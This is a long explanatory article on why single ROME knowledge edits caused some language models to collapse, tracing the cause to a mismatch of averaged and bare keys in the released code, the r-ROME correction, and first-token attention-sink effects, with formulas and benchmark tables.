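# Why single ROME edits broke language models, and the r-ROME correction

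## ROME and the discovery of edits that break a model, 2022 to February 2024

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is a method for changing one fact in a language model without retraining it. It is a form of model editing, also called knowledge editing, which directly alters a trained model to change its answer about a fact, such as who leads a country or where a company has its headquarters. Retraining a large model to update one fact is very expensive, whereas a ROME edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card. The edit adds a single computed correction to one matrix of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

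*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME with strong test results, and researchers soon compared other methods against it. Early in 2024, three groups found that using ROME to edit any one of a few facts broke the whole model. After a single such edit, the model produced gibberish and scored no better than chance on ordinary tasks. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli then traced the failure to the released code, which used two different vectors where the published formula has one. Their corrected version is called r-ROME.

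### How ROME changes a fact

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and predicts the next token. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, continues with "Seattle". Suppose someone wants it to continue with "Paris".

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. To find out which part matters for facts, Meng and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 prompts that it completed correctly. They added random noise to the tokens of the subject, such as "Space Needle", which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Then they repeated the noisy run while restoring selected internal states to their clean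 values. Restoring one state at the subject's last token, in a middle layer, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. At that token, the MLPs contributed 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. So ROME edits the MLP of one middle layer, the eighteenth in GPT-2 XL, at the subject's last token.

Meng and colleagues treat this MLP as a store of keys and values. The first of its two weight matrices, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector, the key k. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to produce the layer's output, the value. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention.) At the last token of "Space Needle", the key represents the Space Needle, and the value Wk carries information that later layers use to produce "Seattle". ROME changes the fact by altering W so that the same key produces a different value.

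ROME first needs a key. The vector at the subject's last token varies with the text before it, so Meng and colleagues have the model generate 50 random token sequences, each 2 to 10 tokens long, put each one in front of the subject, and take the mean of the resulting keys, called the averaged key. The appendix to their paper describes a smaller set of 20 prefixes, ten of length 5 and ten of length 10. It also reports that using no prefix, which amounts to using the bare key, lowered the combined test score from 89.2 to 86.1. Longer prefixes, or more of them, made almost no difference.

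ROME finds the new value, v, by optimization, without yet changing any weights. It searches for a vector that, when it replaces the layer's output at the last token of "Space Needle", makes the model answer "Paris". It averages over the random prefixes here too, so that v produces this answer in different contexts. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" discourages changes to what kind of thing the model treats the Space Needle as.

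What remains is to write the pair (k, v) into W with as little harm as possible to everything else there. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys already in the store, and V the matrix of their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best least-squares fit to WK ≈ V. They look for a new matrix Ŵ that solves

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v.

In words: keep the errors on the old pairs as small as possible, and get the new pair exactly right. This is a textbook problem. Write C for KKᵀ, which records how strongly the components of the keys vary together. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to find. The original matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and because C is symmetric, Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The condition Ŵk = v then fixes Λ, and the update matrix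 Δ = Ŵ − W is

Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Nobody can list all the keys in a trained model, so the method estimates C once from 100,000 keys that the layer produces on Wikipedia text. The estimate determines C only up to a constant factor, which cancels out of the formula.

The factor v − Wk is the difference between the output the edit requires and the layer's current output. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines which inputs receive that correction. For another key q, the layer's output shifts by v − Wk times the ratio (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. When q is the Space Needle's own key, the ratio is 1 and the full correction is applied. For an unrelated subject's key, the ratio should be close to 0. If the denominator, a single number, were very small, the whole matrix Δ would be very large. All four occurrences of k in the formula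 stand for the averaged key.

A matrix that is one column times one row has rank one, which is why the method is called *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*. Users of the code that Meng and colleagues released don't see any of this math. They supply a prompt with a gap for the subject, the subject itself, and the new answer.

### CounterFact and the results of 2022

Existing tests often asked for changes that a model already found fairly likely. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model, each with a low initial probability compared with the truth. Three measures matter most:

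- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt itself.
- Generalization is the same share on paraphrases of the prompt, two for each fact.
- Locality, which the 2022 paper calls specificity, is the share of prompts about neighboring subjects on which the old answer, still correct there, remains the more probable. For the Space Needle these would be other places in Seattle. Each fact comes with ten.

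The combined Score is the harmonic mean of the three, which drops sharply if any of them is low. On 7,500 CounterFact records, ROME scored 89.2 on GPT-2 XL, with efficacy of 100.0, generalization of 96.4 and locality of 75.4. On 2,000 records, it scored 91.5 on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. The next best method, fine-tuning with a cap on how far each weight could change, scored 66.9 and 68.7 on the same two models. The unedited GPT-2 XL has a locality of 78.1, so ROME appeared to affect the neighbors very little.

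Those results explain ROME's popularity, but Meng and colleagues had presented it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. It edits one fact at a time, and they wrote that it was "not intended as a practical method for large-scale model training". They developed a successor, MEMIT, which edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

### Sequential editing and the first disabling edits

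Keeping a model up to date takes more than one edit. In a study reported in January 2024, Akshat Gupta, Anurag Rao and Gopala Anumanchipalli applied CounterFact edits one after another to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, letting the edits accumulate in each model. Along the way, they rechecked earlier edits and tested the models on standard language tasks such as sentiment classification and paraphrase detection.

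The damage came in two phases. At first the model gradually lost earlier edits. In one sample, it had lost about 30% of them after 600 edits with ROME, compared with about 10% with MEMIT. Then, in a single step, it lost almost all its earlier edits, its task scores fell to zero and its text became incoherent. Given a prompt about the television network that airs a talk show, it repeated the word "CBS" over and over. This breakdown came after about 100 to 1,000 ROME edits, depending on the sample of facts.

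A slow build-up of damage fits the first phase but not the second. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tracked how far the edited layer had moved from its original weights and found that the distance rose in steps, with each jump coinciding with a breakdown. They called the edits behind these jumps disabling edits.

They then took the facts behind these jumps and made each one the first edit to a fresh model. That single edit still broke the model and changed its weights by about as much as it had in the long sequence. When they ran the same check on the edits that had broken models under MEMIT, the fresh model did not break.

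Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli concluded that disabling edits were a fundamental limitation of ROME and disproved its underlying hypothesis that changing one layer is enough to edit a fact. Their experiment shows only that ROME, as then implemented, could not make these particular edits safely. It leaves open whether some other change to the same layer could.

### One edit at a time, across all of CounterFact

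To find single edits that could disable a model, Yang, Sun and colleagues tested every fact separately in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (February 2024). For each fact, they made one edit to the original model and looked for signs of collapse.

Running a full set of tasks after each of tens of thousands of edits would have taken far too long, so the researchers used perplexity as a faster check. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary human text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower is better. Their quick version used 50 English sentences. To test whether perplexity reflected task performance, they prepared 23 versions of each model at different levels of perplexity and found that performance fell as perplexity rose. They counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. The unedited models had a perplexity of between about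 37 and 68.

ROME edits using facts from CounterFact collapsed GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85, and Llama2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, in 21. These cases made up less than 0.4% of the facts for each model. No ROME edit caused a collapse on zsRE, an older question-answering dataset also used to test editing.

For each model, Yang and colleagues took the edited version with the highest perplexity and ran it on three tasks. In PIQA, the model picks the better of two answers about everyday physical situations. In HellaSwag, it picks the best of four endings to a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage.

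| Model | Perplexity, before → after | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.39 → 179,837.93 | 70.8% → 52.7% | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0% |
| GPT-J | 50.34 → 184,391.46 | 75.4% → 51.9% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 37.25 → 7,751.07 | 78.5% → 50.9% | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% |
| Guessing | | 50% | 25% | 0% |

These are the worst cases, one per model. But the 30 GPT-J versions with the highest perplexity also did markedly worse on all three tasks, so the damage was not limited to one unusual edit.

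The three lists of harmful facts overlapped and together contained 107 different facts. Yang and colleagues applied all 107 to Llama2-7b in sequence, and in a separate run applied 107 ordinary facts from CounterFact. After the ordinary facts, ROME left the model almost unchanged, with a perplexity of 37.5 and a PIQA score of 78.0%. After the harmful ones, the perplexity was 1.19 × 10¹¹. Two other methods, constrained fine-tuning and a learned editor called MEND, broke the model even on the ordinary facts. ROME was therefore among the least damaging methods for most facts, but it broke the model on a few, many of which had a single common word as their subject.

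The failure is easy to reproduce on facts outside the original lists. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, and perplexity rose fiftyfold. The size of the update matrix, normally around 10 by their measure, was off by three orders of magnitude. Two other false edits, placing Sri Lanka south of Australia and making Paris the capital of Germany, did not cause this kind of damage.

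### Why the usual measures missed it

ROME had been public for about two years by then, and many researchers had tested it on CounterFact itself. They missed the edits that break a model partly because these were too rare to noticeably change the average scores. If Yang and colleagues' rate for GPT-2 XL held in the 2022 test of 7,500 records, about 26 of those edits would have destroyed the model. Even if all 26 had scored zero on locality, the average would have dropped by roughly a quarter of a point, less than the published margin of error of 0.7.

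Checking locality for individual edits would not have helped much either. Of two GPT-2 XL edits from Yang and colleagues, the one that broke the model had the better locality score. It changed the maker of Motion, a piece of Apple software, to Microsoft. Its locality was a perfect 1, but the edited model's perplexity was 6,274.74 and its PIQA accuracy was down to 54.6%, close to guessing. The other edit moved the headquarters of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto. Its locality was 0, the worst possible score, but perplexity was 68.38 and PIQA accuracy was 70.8%, both about the same as in the unedited model.

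Yang and colleagues blame the small number of unrelated questions used for each locality score and the trivial task of completing a few tokens. The CounterFact measures are also weak because they compare the probabilities of only two answers, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. A model that would generate nonsense still passes the efficacy test if "Paris" is slightly less improbable than "Seattle".

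The 2022 paper did include two checks on generated text, one for fluency and one for consistency. The fluency score measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences and drops when text repeats itself. The broken Motion model scored 612 and the healthy Vanderbilt model 643, while the unedited GPT-2 XL averages about 627, so a reader would hardly have suspected a collapse. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found a starker example, in which a jumble of "and", "is" and stray punctuation got the same fluency score as a grammatical paragraph about languages. The consistency score, which compares the text with reference articles, was higher for the broken model than for the healthy one.

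In a human evaluation by Meng and colleagues, fifteen volunteers had found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning, a difference the automatic measures did not detect. This was a faint warning, but the comparison covered only 50 edited facts, and the loss of fluency may well have had nothing to do with collapse. Meng and colleagues had also noted that the locality score on zsRE was poor at detecting damage to a model.

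### Explanations in February 2024

A third group, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), found the same failure by a different method in *WilKE*. They made 1,024 consecutive edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using facts that the models already had right. To measure side effects, they edited a fact, edited it back and measured how far the weights remained from their original values. The difference was small for most edits but spiked for a few, which the group called a "toxicity flash". The same facts caused spikes regardless of the order of the edits, and also when edited alone. The group listed eleven such facts for GPT-2 XL and found that mostly the same facts caused spikes in GPT-J. One of these edits moved Germany to Antarctica. The group also found that these edits scored reasonably well on the usual single-edit tests.

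They argued that ROME edits the wrong layer. When they traced the troublesome facts through GPT-2 XL, the important information came from the first five layers, well before the one ROME changes, whereas other facts drew on a wider spread of layers. Their own editor, WilKE, chooses a layer for each fact. After 1,024 edits it beat the best existing method by 46.2% on GPT-2 XL and 67.8% on GPT-J, but its overall scores were still only 19.3 and 14.6 out of 100. Choosing a better layer evidently helps, but it does not explain why ROME's calculation at its usual layer produces an enormous update for Germany and a normal one for most other subjects.

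Yang and colleagues compared the edited layer of a collapsed Llama2-7b with that of a stable one and found far larger changes in the collapsed model, but they left the reason to future work. All three groups had now seen updates much too large for a handful of facts. Meng and colleagues had derived their formula so that an edit would disturb the rest of the layer as little as possible, but at the end of February 2024 none of the three groups had worked out which term in the formula was going wrong.

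## Tracing the fault to two different keys, March to October 2024

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli posted the first version of *Rebuilding ROME* in March 2024. They had rewritten ROME from the published formula and the collapses had stopped, but they could not explain why. In a second version, in April, they traced the collapses to the use of two different keys in the code that Meng and colleagues had released. They finished the final version in October, and it was published in November at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

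### The search for the cause

The researchers used two measures to detect disabling edits. The first was the size of the update matrix, calculated as its norm divided by its number of entries. The second was the entropy of the words in ten texts generated by the edited model. A model that keeps repeating one word uses very little of its vocabulary, so its entropy is low.

Using the released code, they made 5,000 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-J, each starting from the original model. The edits fell into two clusters, one with much larger updates than the other. GPT-2 XL showed a similar pattern. When they let edits accumulate in one model, every run eventually collapsed, always on a fact from the cluster with larger updates.

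They then examined the optimization problem behind ROME and, after what they call "a long inquiry", found no reason for these updates to be so large, which left the code as the remaining possible cause.

### The published formula and the one in the code

Write k_avg for the averaged key and k_bare for the bare key. The published update matrix is

Δ = (v − Wk_avg)(C⁻¹k_avg)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k_avg)ᵀk_avg).

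The released code computes

Δ = (v − Wk_bare)(C⁻¹k_avg)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k_avg)ᵀk_bare).

The change to the denominator causes the damage. In the published formula, the denominator multiplies a key by itself, with C⁻¹ in between, so it is a kind of squared length that is always positive and is small only if the key is small. The denominator in the code multiplies two different vectors. Its value is close to the published one if the vectors point in similar directions, but if they are nearly at right angles, as measured by C⁻¹, it is close to zero and the update becomes very large.

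The mismatch is easy to overlook because the code splits the calculation between two files, identified in the *Rebuilding ROME* repository as compute_u.py and compute_v.py. The function compute_u calculates the averaged key, multiplies it by C⁻¹, scales the result to length 1 and returns it as a vector u.

The function compute_v first finds the new value v by optimization, with the prefixes in place. It then runs the prompt again without a prefix and reads the bare key and the layer's current output, Wk_bare, at the subject's last token. It subtracts this output from v and divides the result by the dot product of u and the bare key. The update matrix is the column that compute_v returns times the row u. Scaling u to length 1 doesn't change the update matrix, because u appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator.

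Only the dot product could make the update this large. During the optimization, compute_v caps the distance v can move from the layer's original output at a fixed multiple of that output's length, and u has length 1. The function prints the dot product under the label "Division Factor", so anyone who ran a disabling edit could have seen it on the screen.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found the same fault independently. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, they split the update into numerator and denominator and found that the denominators were far smaller for edits that broke the model.

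The paper's formula is the one to use for reproducing the fault, because the formula on the front page of the r-ROME repository has the bare key twice in the denominator. That would make the denominator a squared length again, which would not approach zero just because the two keys differ.

### Why a broken edit still gives the right answer

The paper does not work out what the faulty formula does to the layer, but a few lines of algebra are enough. Multiply the code's update matrix by the bare key:

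Δk_bare = (v − Wk_bare) × (C⁻¹k_avg)ᵀk_bare / ((C⁻¹k_avg)ᵀk_bare) = v − Wk_bare.

The fraction cancels as long as its denominator is nonzero, however small. The edited matrix W + Δ therefore turns the bare key into exactly v. The efficacy test uses the same prompt with nothing in front of it, so the edited layer gives the intended output at the subject's last token, even if the edit has broken the rest of the model. This helps to explain how the released code could reach almost 100% efficacy and still contain the fault.

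The harm shows up on all the other keys. Since W is assumed to be the best fit to the stored pairs, the disturbance to them comes to ‖ΔK‖², the sum of the squared changes in the layer's output over all stored keys. Any update that gives the right answer on the bare prompt must satisfy Δk_bare = v − Wk_bare. By the same derivation that Meng and colleagues used, the least disturbing one has the bare key in all four places of the formula. Dividing ‖ΔK‖ for the code's update by ‖ΔK‖ for this smallest sufficient update gives

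√((k_avgᵀC⁻¹k_avg)(k_bareᵀC⁻¹k_bare)) / |k_avgᵀC⁻¹k_bare| = 1 / |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the two keys, with C⁻¹ used to measure lengths and angles. If the keys point the same way, the ratio is 1 and the code does no extra harm. At 60 degrees the disturbance is twice what it needs to be, and at 89 degrees it is 57 times. There is no upper limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

### A worked example and two repairs

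Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli repaired the formula in two ways. r-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere, as Meng and colleagues had intended. p-ROME uses the bare key everywhere, which also tests whether averaging over prefixes is worthwhile.

A toy layer with two inputs and one output shows how the three versions differ. Let C be the identity matrix, W zero and v = 1, and let the keys be k_avg = (3, 1) and k_bare = (−0.3, 1). The denominator in the code is 3 × (−0.3) + 1 × 1 = 0.1. In the published formula, it is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10.

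| Version | Update Δ | Output for averaged key | Output for bare key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | (30, 10) | 100 | 1 |
| r-ROME | (0.3, 0.1) | 1 | 0.01 |
| p-ROME | (−0.28, 0.92) | 0.09 | 1 |

The code's update is 100 times the size of r-ROME's and 33 times the size of p-ROME's, which is the smallest update that produces the intended answer on the bare prompt. The layer's output is exactly 1 on the bare prompt. But when other words come before the subject, the key may be closer to the averaged key, and the output is then around 100 when it should be 1.

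The edit also affects unrelated subjects. Suppose r-ROME would apply 1% of the correction to another subject's key, which is harmless. The released code multiplies that by 100, so the other subject receives the full correction. The same happens at every token whose key overlaps even slightly with the averaged one, so an edit to one fact can ruin text on any topic.

r-ROME also has a weakness. Its output for the bare key in the table is 0.01, so the edit has almost no effect on the prompt as the user typed it. The example is extreme, because for most facts the two keys are close enough that an edit written for one also works for the other. When they are far apart, no version in the table gives the right output for both.

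### Results on separate edits

In the plots for 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the updates from r-ROME and p-ROME are orders of magnitude smaller than those from the released code. r-ROME uses only the averaged key, while p-ROME uses only the bare key. Since both versions worked, the damage comes from mixing the two keys, not from either key by itself.

This overturned the conclusion two of the three researchers had reached in January, that disabling edits were a fundamental limitation of ROME. It also weakened the proposal by Hu and colleagues that ROME breaks models by editing the wrong layer, because r-ROME edits the same layer as ROME.

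*Rebuilding ROME* reports the usual CounterFact measures for all three versions:

| Test | Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 5,000 separate edits | Released code | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 89.32 |
| | r-ROME | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 92.22 |
| | p-ROME | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 91.42 |
| GPT-2 XL, 5,000 separate edits | Released code | 99.94 | 96.38 | 75.80 | 89.35 |
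| | r-ROME | 98.98 | 95.75 | 76.39 | 89.18 |
| | p-ROME | 99.68 | 88.67 | 76.28 | 87.15 |
| GPT-J, 5,000 sequential edits | Released code | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| | r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| | p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

The researchers say in their abstract that r-ROME prevents collapse and also improves generalization and locality. The results for separate edits to GPT-J fit that claim, as generalization rose by 2.8 points and locality by 4.8. On GPT-2 XL, though, generalization fell by 0.6 points, locality rose by 0.6 and the combined Score fell slightly.

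Even the improvement on GPT-J is uncertain, because it is measured against the figures for the released code. Meng and colleagues had reported a higher Score (91.5), generalization (99.1) and locality (78.9) for ROME on the same model. Compared with those figures, which come from a different sample of facts, r-ROME's generalization is no better, its locality is 1.7 points higher and its Score is 0.7 points higher. The March version of the paper also listed the results now given for the released code on GPT-J under GPT-2 XL.

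Preventing collapse also cannot explain a gain of 4.8 points. At the rate found in the February scan of CounterFact, edits to about 19 of the 5,000 facts would break GPT-J. Preventing all of these collapses could raise an average by at most 0.4 points. The case for r-ROME is therefore based on stability, and the evidence that it improves ordinary edits is weak.

r-ROME is slightly less effective than the released code, as expected from the algebra, because only the released code guarantees the right output on the bare prompt. On GPT-2 XL, the number of edits that failed on their own prompt rose from 3 in 5,000 to 51, and on GPT-J from 4 to 13. The successful edits were also a little weaker on average. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer's lead in probability over the old one shrank from 97.9 to 93.4 percentage points.

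p-ROME does better on the bare prompt and worse on paraphrases. Its generalization on GPT-2 XL was only 88.67, seven points below r-ROME's, which agrees with the drop that Meng and colleagues had seen in 2022 when they left out the prefixes. On GPT-J the difference was just two points. Averaging over prefixes does seem to help an edit carry over to other wordings, at least in the smaller model.

### 5,000 edits in a row

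Sequential editing was the harder test, since one disabling edit is enough to end a run. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli made the same 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another. As the edits accumulated, they tested the model on four tasks from GLUE, a standard language-understanding benchmark: judging the sentiment of a sentence, detecting paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Their script runs these tasks after every 20 edits.

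With the released code, the model collapsed almost immediately, as in the January study. With r-ROME, the updates stayed orders of magnitude smaller and grew smoothly, without a sudden collapse. A sequence of this length should contain about 19 facts that could break GPT-J under the old code, so the lack of a collapse is good evidence that the correction works. GPT-2 XL gave similar results.

The CounterFact measures at the end of the run show a similar pattern. With the released code, all three are not far above 50, roughly the score of a model choosing at random between the old and new answers. With r-ROME, efficacy was still 97.92 and generalization 96.23.

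Its locality, however, fell to 59.52, from 80.62 when the edits were made separately. On questions about neighboring subjects, the correct answer was on average only 0.16 percentage points more probable than the false one. The combined Score of 80.20 understates this loss of locality. The researchers describe sequential editing "without loss of performance", but they also list a decline at scale among the paper's limitations.

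Late in the GPT-J run, the model edited with p-ROME kept more of its GLUE performance than the one edited with r-ROME. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that the random prefixes add noise. On GPT-2 XL, r-ROME kept more, and they attributed this to the smaller model's poorer ability to generalize, but they tested neither explanation.

The preprint, unlike the conference text, also gives fluency scores for the GPT-J run. r-ROME scored 591, the model that had collapsed under the released code scored 570, and p-ROME scored 504. So p-ROME, which did best on the GLUE tasks, produced the most repetitive text by this measure, and the collapsed model again got a respectable score.

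Neither repair explains why the old code had worked for so many facts. In the preprint, the researchers also used the released code to make separate edits with zsRE, the question-answering dataset. Every update was small, and every edited model wrote coherent text. They noted that CounterFact inserts less probable facts than zsRE, uses sentences to complete instead of questions, and has single-word new answers, most of them single tokens. Any of these differences might have mattered, but they left the question to others.

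## Why only certain facts caused collapse, June 2024

The released code used two different keys for every edit, yet fewer than 1 in 200 CounterFact edits broke a model. The damage depends on the angle between the averaged key and the bare key, so a few subjects must have keys nearly at right angles. In a June 2024 preprint, *The Fall of ROME: Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues worked out which subjects these are and why.

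### Denominators in collapse cases

The researchers compared the facts whose edits had collapsed each model in February with 1,000 other CounterFact facts. They edited each fact with the released code and measured the numerator and denominator of the update.

| Model | Facts | Numerator, average norm | Denominator, average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Collapse | 168.55 | 0.04 |
| | Normal | 79.91 | 9.60 |
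| GPT-J | Collapse | 140.27 | 0.04 |
| | Normal | 88.69 | 12.78 |
| Llama2-7b | Collapse | 4.57 | 0.01 |
| | Normal | 16.52 | 2.63 |

On GPT-2 XL, the numerator was about twice as large in collapse cases, but the denominator was about 240 times smaller. On Llama2-7b, both were smaller, so only the denominator can explain the oversized updates.

Yang and colleagues then used the averaged key throughout. They call this version C-ROME, but it is the same correction as r-ROME. On the collapse cases, the worst perplexity on GPT-2 XL fell from 26,084.66 to 70.71, compared with 68.77 for the unedited model. On GPT-J it fell from 25,909.24 to 51.77, and on Llama2-7b from 10,574.76 to 33.20. Edits to normal facts had done little damage before, and the correction barely changed their results.

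### One-token subjects at the start of a prompt

In nearly all the collapse cases for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Examples from the February study by Yang and colleagues include "France is a part of the", edited to continue with "FIFA", and "Xbox is a product of", edited to continue with "Dodge".

These models process text from left to right, so attention at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The first token can attend only to itself, and its internal state and key develop differently from those of later tokens.

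ROME reads the key at the subject's last token. In "France is a part of the", that token is also the first token of the prompt, so the bare key is a first-token key. The averaged key uses random text before "France", which makes the key for "France" resemble that of any other word. The two keys are therefore very different, and the denominator is almost zero.

A longer subject such as "Space Needle" can open a prompt safely because its last token is not the first token of the prompt. A one-token subject is also safe if other words come before it. Of the three edits Benz and colleagues made to GPT-2 XL, only the one about China did damage, because "China" is a one-token subject and opened its prompt. "Sri Lanka" has more than one token, and "Germany" came after "The capital of". Edits about Germany are not always safe, since "Germany" was the subject of one of the harmful edits that Hu and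 colleagues had found in February.

Many CounterFact prompts open with their subject, including 55% of those tested in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). The collapse cases must therefore be rare mainly because they involve one-token subjects. CounterFact contains many longer names, such as Vanderbilt University.

The pattern can also be used to find new harmful edits. In the February study, before they had an explanation, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write false facts about well-known one-word subjects placed at the start of the prompt. Of the 1,392 distinct facts it produced, 469 (34%) collapsed GPT-2 XL, roughly a hundred times the rate in CounterFact. The subjects had to be one word, not one token, and a tokenizer splits many words into several tokens, which may be why most of the facts did no harm.

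### Testing the explanation

Yang and colleagues first checked whether the unusual keys were related to editing. They plotted the keys of first tokens from ordinary prompts in GPT-2 XL and found them just as unusual as the collapse cases' keys computed without a prefix. When they put random text in front of the collapse prompts, the subjects' keys fell within the normal range. The keys were therefore unusual because the subjects came first in the prompt, not because of the particular facts.

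They suspected the cause was that the first token cannot attend to any other token. For comparison, they used the encoder of Google's T5-3B, where every token can attend to every other, including later ones. They found no significant difference between first and later tokens at any layer they examined. This fits their suspicion, but it is weak evidence on its own because T5 also differs from GPT-2 XL in other ways.

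Llama2-7b offered a better test because the researchers could change the subject's place in the input while keeping the model, the facts and the editing code the same. Its tokenizer adds a special start token to every input, so the subject is never the first token, and the facts that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J did not break Llama2-7b. When the researchers removed the start token, those facts did collapse the model. The same happened with Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, which also normally add a start token.

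Another possible cause was the position embedding, the information a model receives about where each token stands. In collapse cases, the researchers gave the first token the position embedding of the second. They also did the reverse with normal facts whose subject was the second token. They ran Llama2-7b without its start token in both experiments. The table gives average perplexities after editing:

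| Model | Collapse cases, unchanged | First token given second position | Normal cases, unchanged | Second token given first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19,877.79 | 1,397.87 | 68.81 | 39,714.90 |
| GPT-J | 28,835.21 | 26,978.14 | 49.03 | 48.68 |
| Llama2-7b | 67,436.51 | 72,692.50 | 33.32 | 2,104.90 |

Position is only part of the cause of collapse in GPT-2 XL. Even with the swap, the lowest perplexity among that model's collapse cases was 1,008.21, above the 1,000 threshold the group had used to define a collapse. In GPT-J, the swap made almost no difference in either direction.

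The difference between models probably comes from how they encode position. GPT-2 XL adds a learned vector to each token, which changes the token's state directly. GPT-J and Llama2-7b instead rotate the vectors that determine how much one token attends to another. A first token attends only to itself whatever the rotation, so changing its position number should not affect its state.

### Why first tokens have unusual keys

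First-token keys are also very similar to one another. Yang and colleagues found that, at the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, their average distance from their center was 0.578, compared with 13.895 for the keys of later tokens. The two groups were about equally spread out until layer 8, after which the first-token keys quickly became more tightly clustered. This may explain why WilKE, the editor that chooses a layer for each fact, had some success with early layers, where first-token keys are not yet so unusual.

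Yang and colleagues left the cause to future research. Much of the answer has since come from work on attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token is usually one.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studied this mainly in Llama and Qwen models. Since the first token attends only to itself, attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This turns its state toward a particular direction, which an early MLP amplifies into a few enormous values known as massive activations. At least 98% of vocabulary items developed them when placed first. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, which shrinks the other values to near zero, so the layer receives almost the same input for different words.

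A key computed from such an input would carry little information about the word, which is consistent with the tight cluster of keys in GPT-2 XL. The match is less clear for Llama2-7b, where Yang and colleagues did not see the keys cluster. But they measured distances between keys, while the 2026 study compared the directions of the models' internal states.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) tested the suspected cause more directly by forcing the sixteenth token of a text to attend only to itself, as a first token must. In Llama-2-7b, the share of attention heads that gave this token more than 30% of their attention on average rose from 0.7% to 84%. In three other models the share rose from almost nothing to between 47% and 74%, but in Mistral-7B it rose only from 4% to 15%. The token also developed massive activations. Changing the first token's rotary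 position had little effect. These experiments did not involve ROME, but they support the idea that a token behaves like a first token because it attends only to itself.

GPT-2 depends more on position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that giving the first token the second position's embedding in the smallest GPT-2 cut the attention that token received to 3% of the original level. Yang and colleagues had made the same change in GPT-2 XL, which greatly reduced the damage.

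This work also suggests an explanation for a few collapse cases in GPT-J that don't fit the pattern, with subjects like "Jackson Jackson". In these cases, the key comes from the second "Jackson". According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated tokens in Llama-2 attract about as much attention as a first token, through the same mechanism. A token that can attend only to copies of itself receives the same information as one that attends only to itself. The second "Jackson" may therefore have a key like a first token's, although nobody appears to have checked this in GPT-J.

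### What the correction costs

r-ROME keeps the model intact on these facts, but it usually fails to make the edit. On the collapse cases, Yang and colleagues measured an efficacy of only 5.19% on GPT-2 XL, or 4 successful edits out of 77. As in the worked example, an edit written for the averaged key barely changes the layer's output for a bare key so different from it.

They proposed putting random text in front of the prompt whenever someone uses the edited model and the subject would otherwise come first. The table shows the results for the collapse cases, in percent:

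| Model | Efficacy, plain prompt | Efficacy, with prefix | Generalization, plain prompt | Generalization, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.19 | 100 | 14.29 | 16.88 |
| GPT-J | 30.59 | 100 | 30.77 | 32.94 |
| Llama2-7b | 18.65 | 12.70 | 12.70 | 12.70 |

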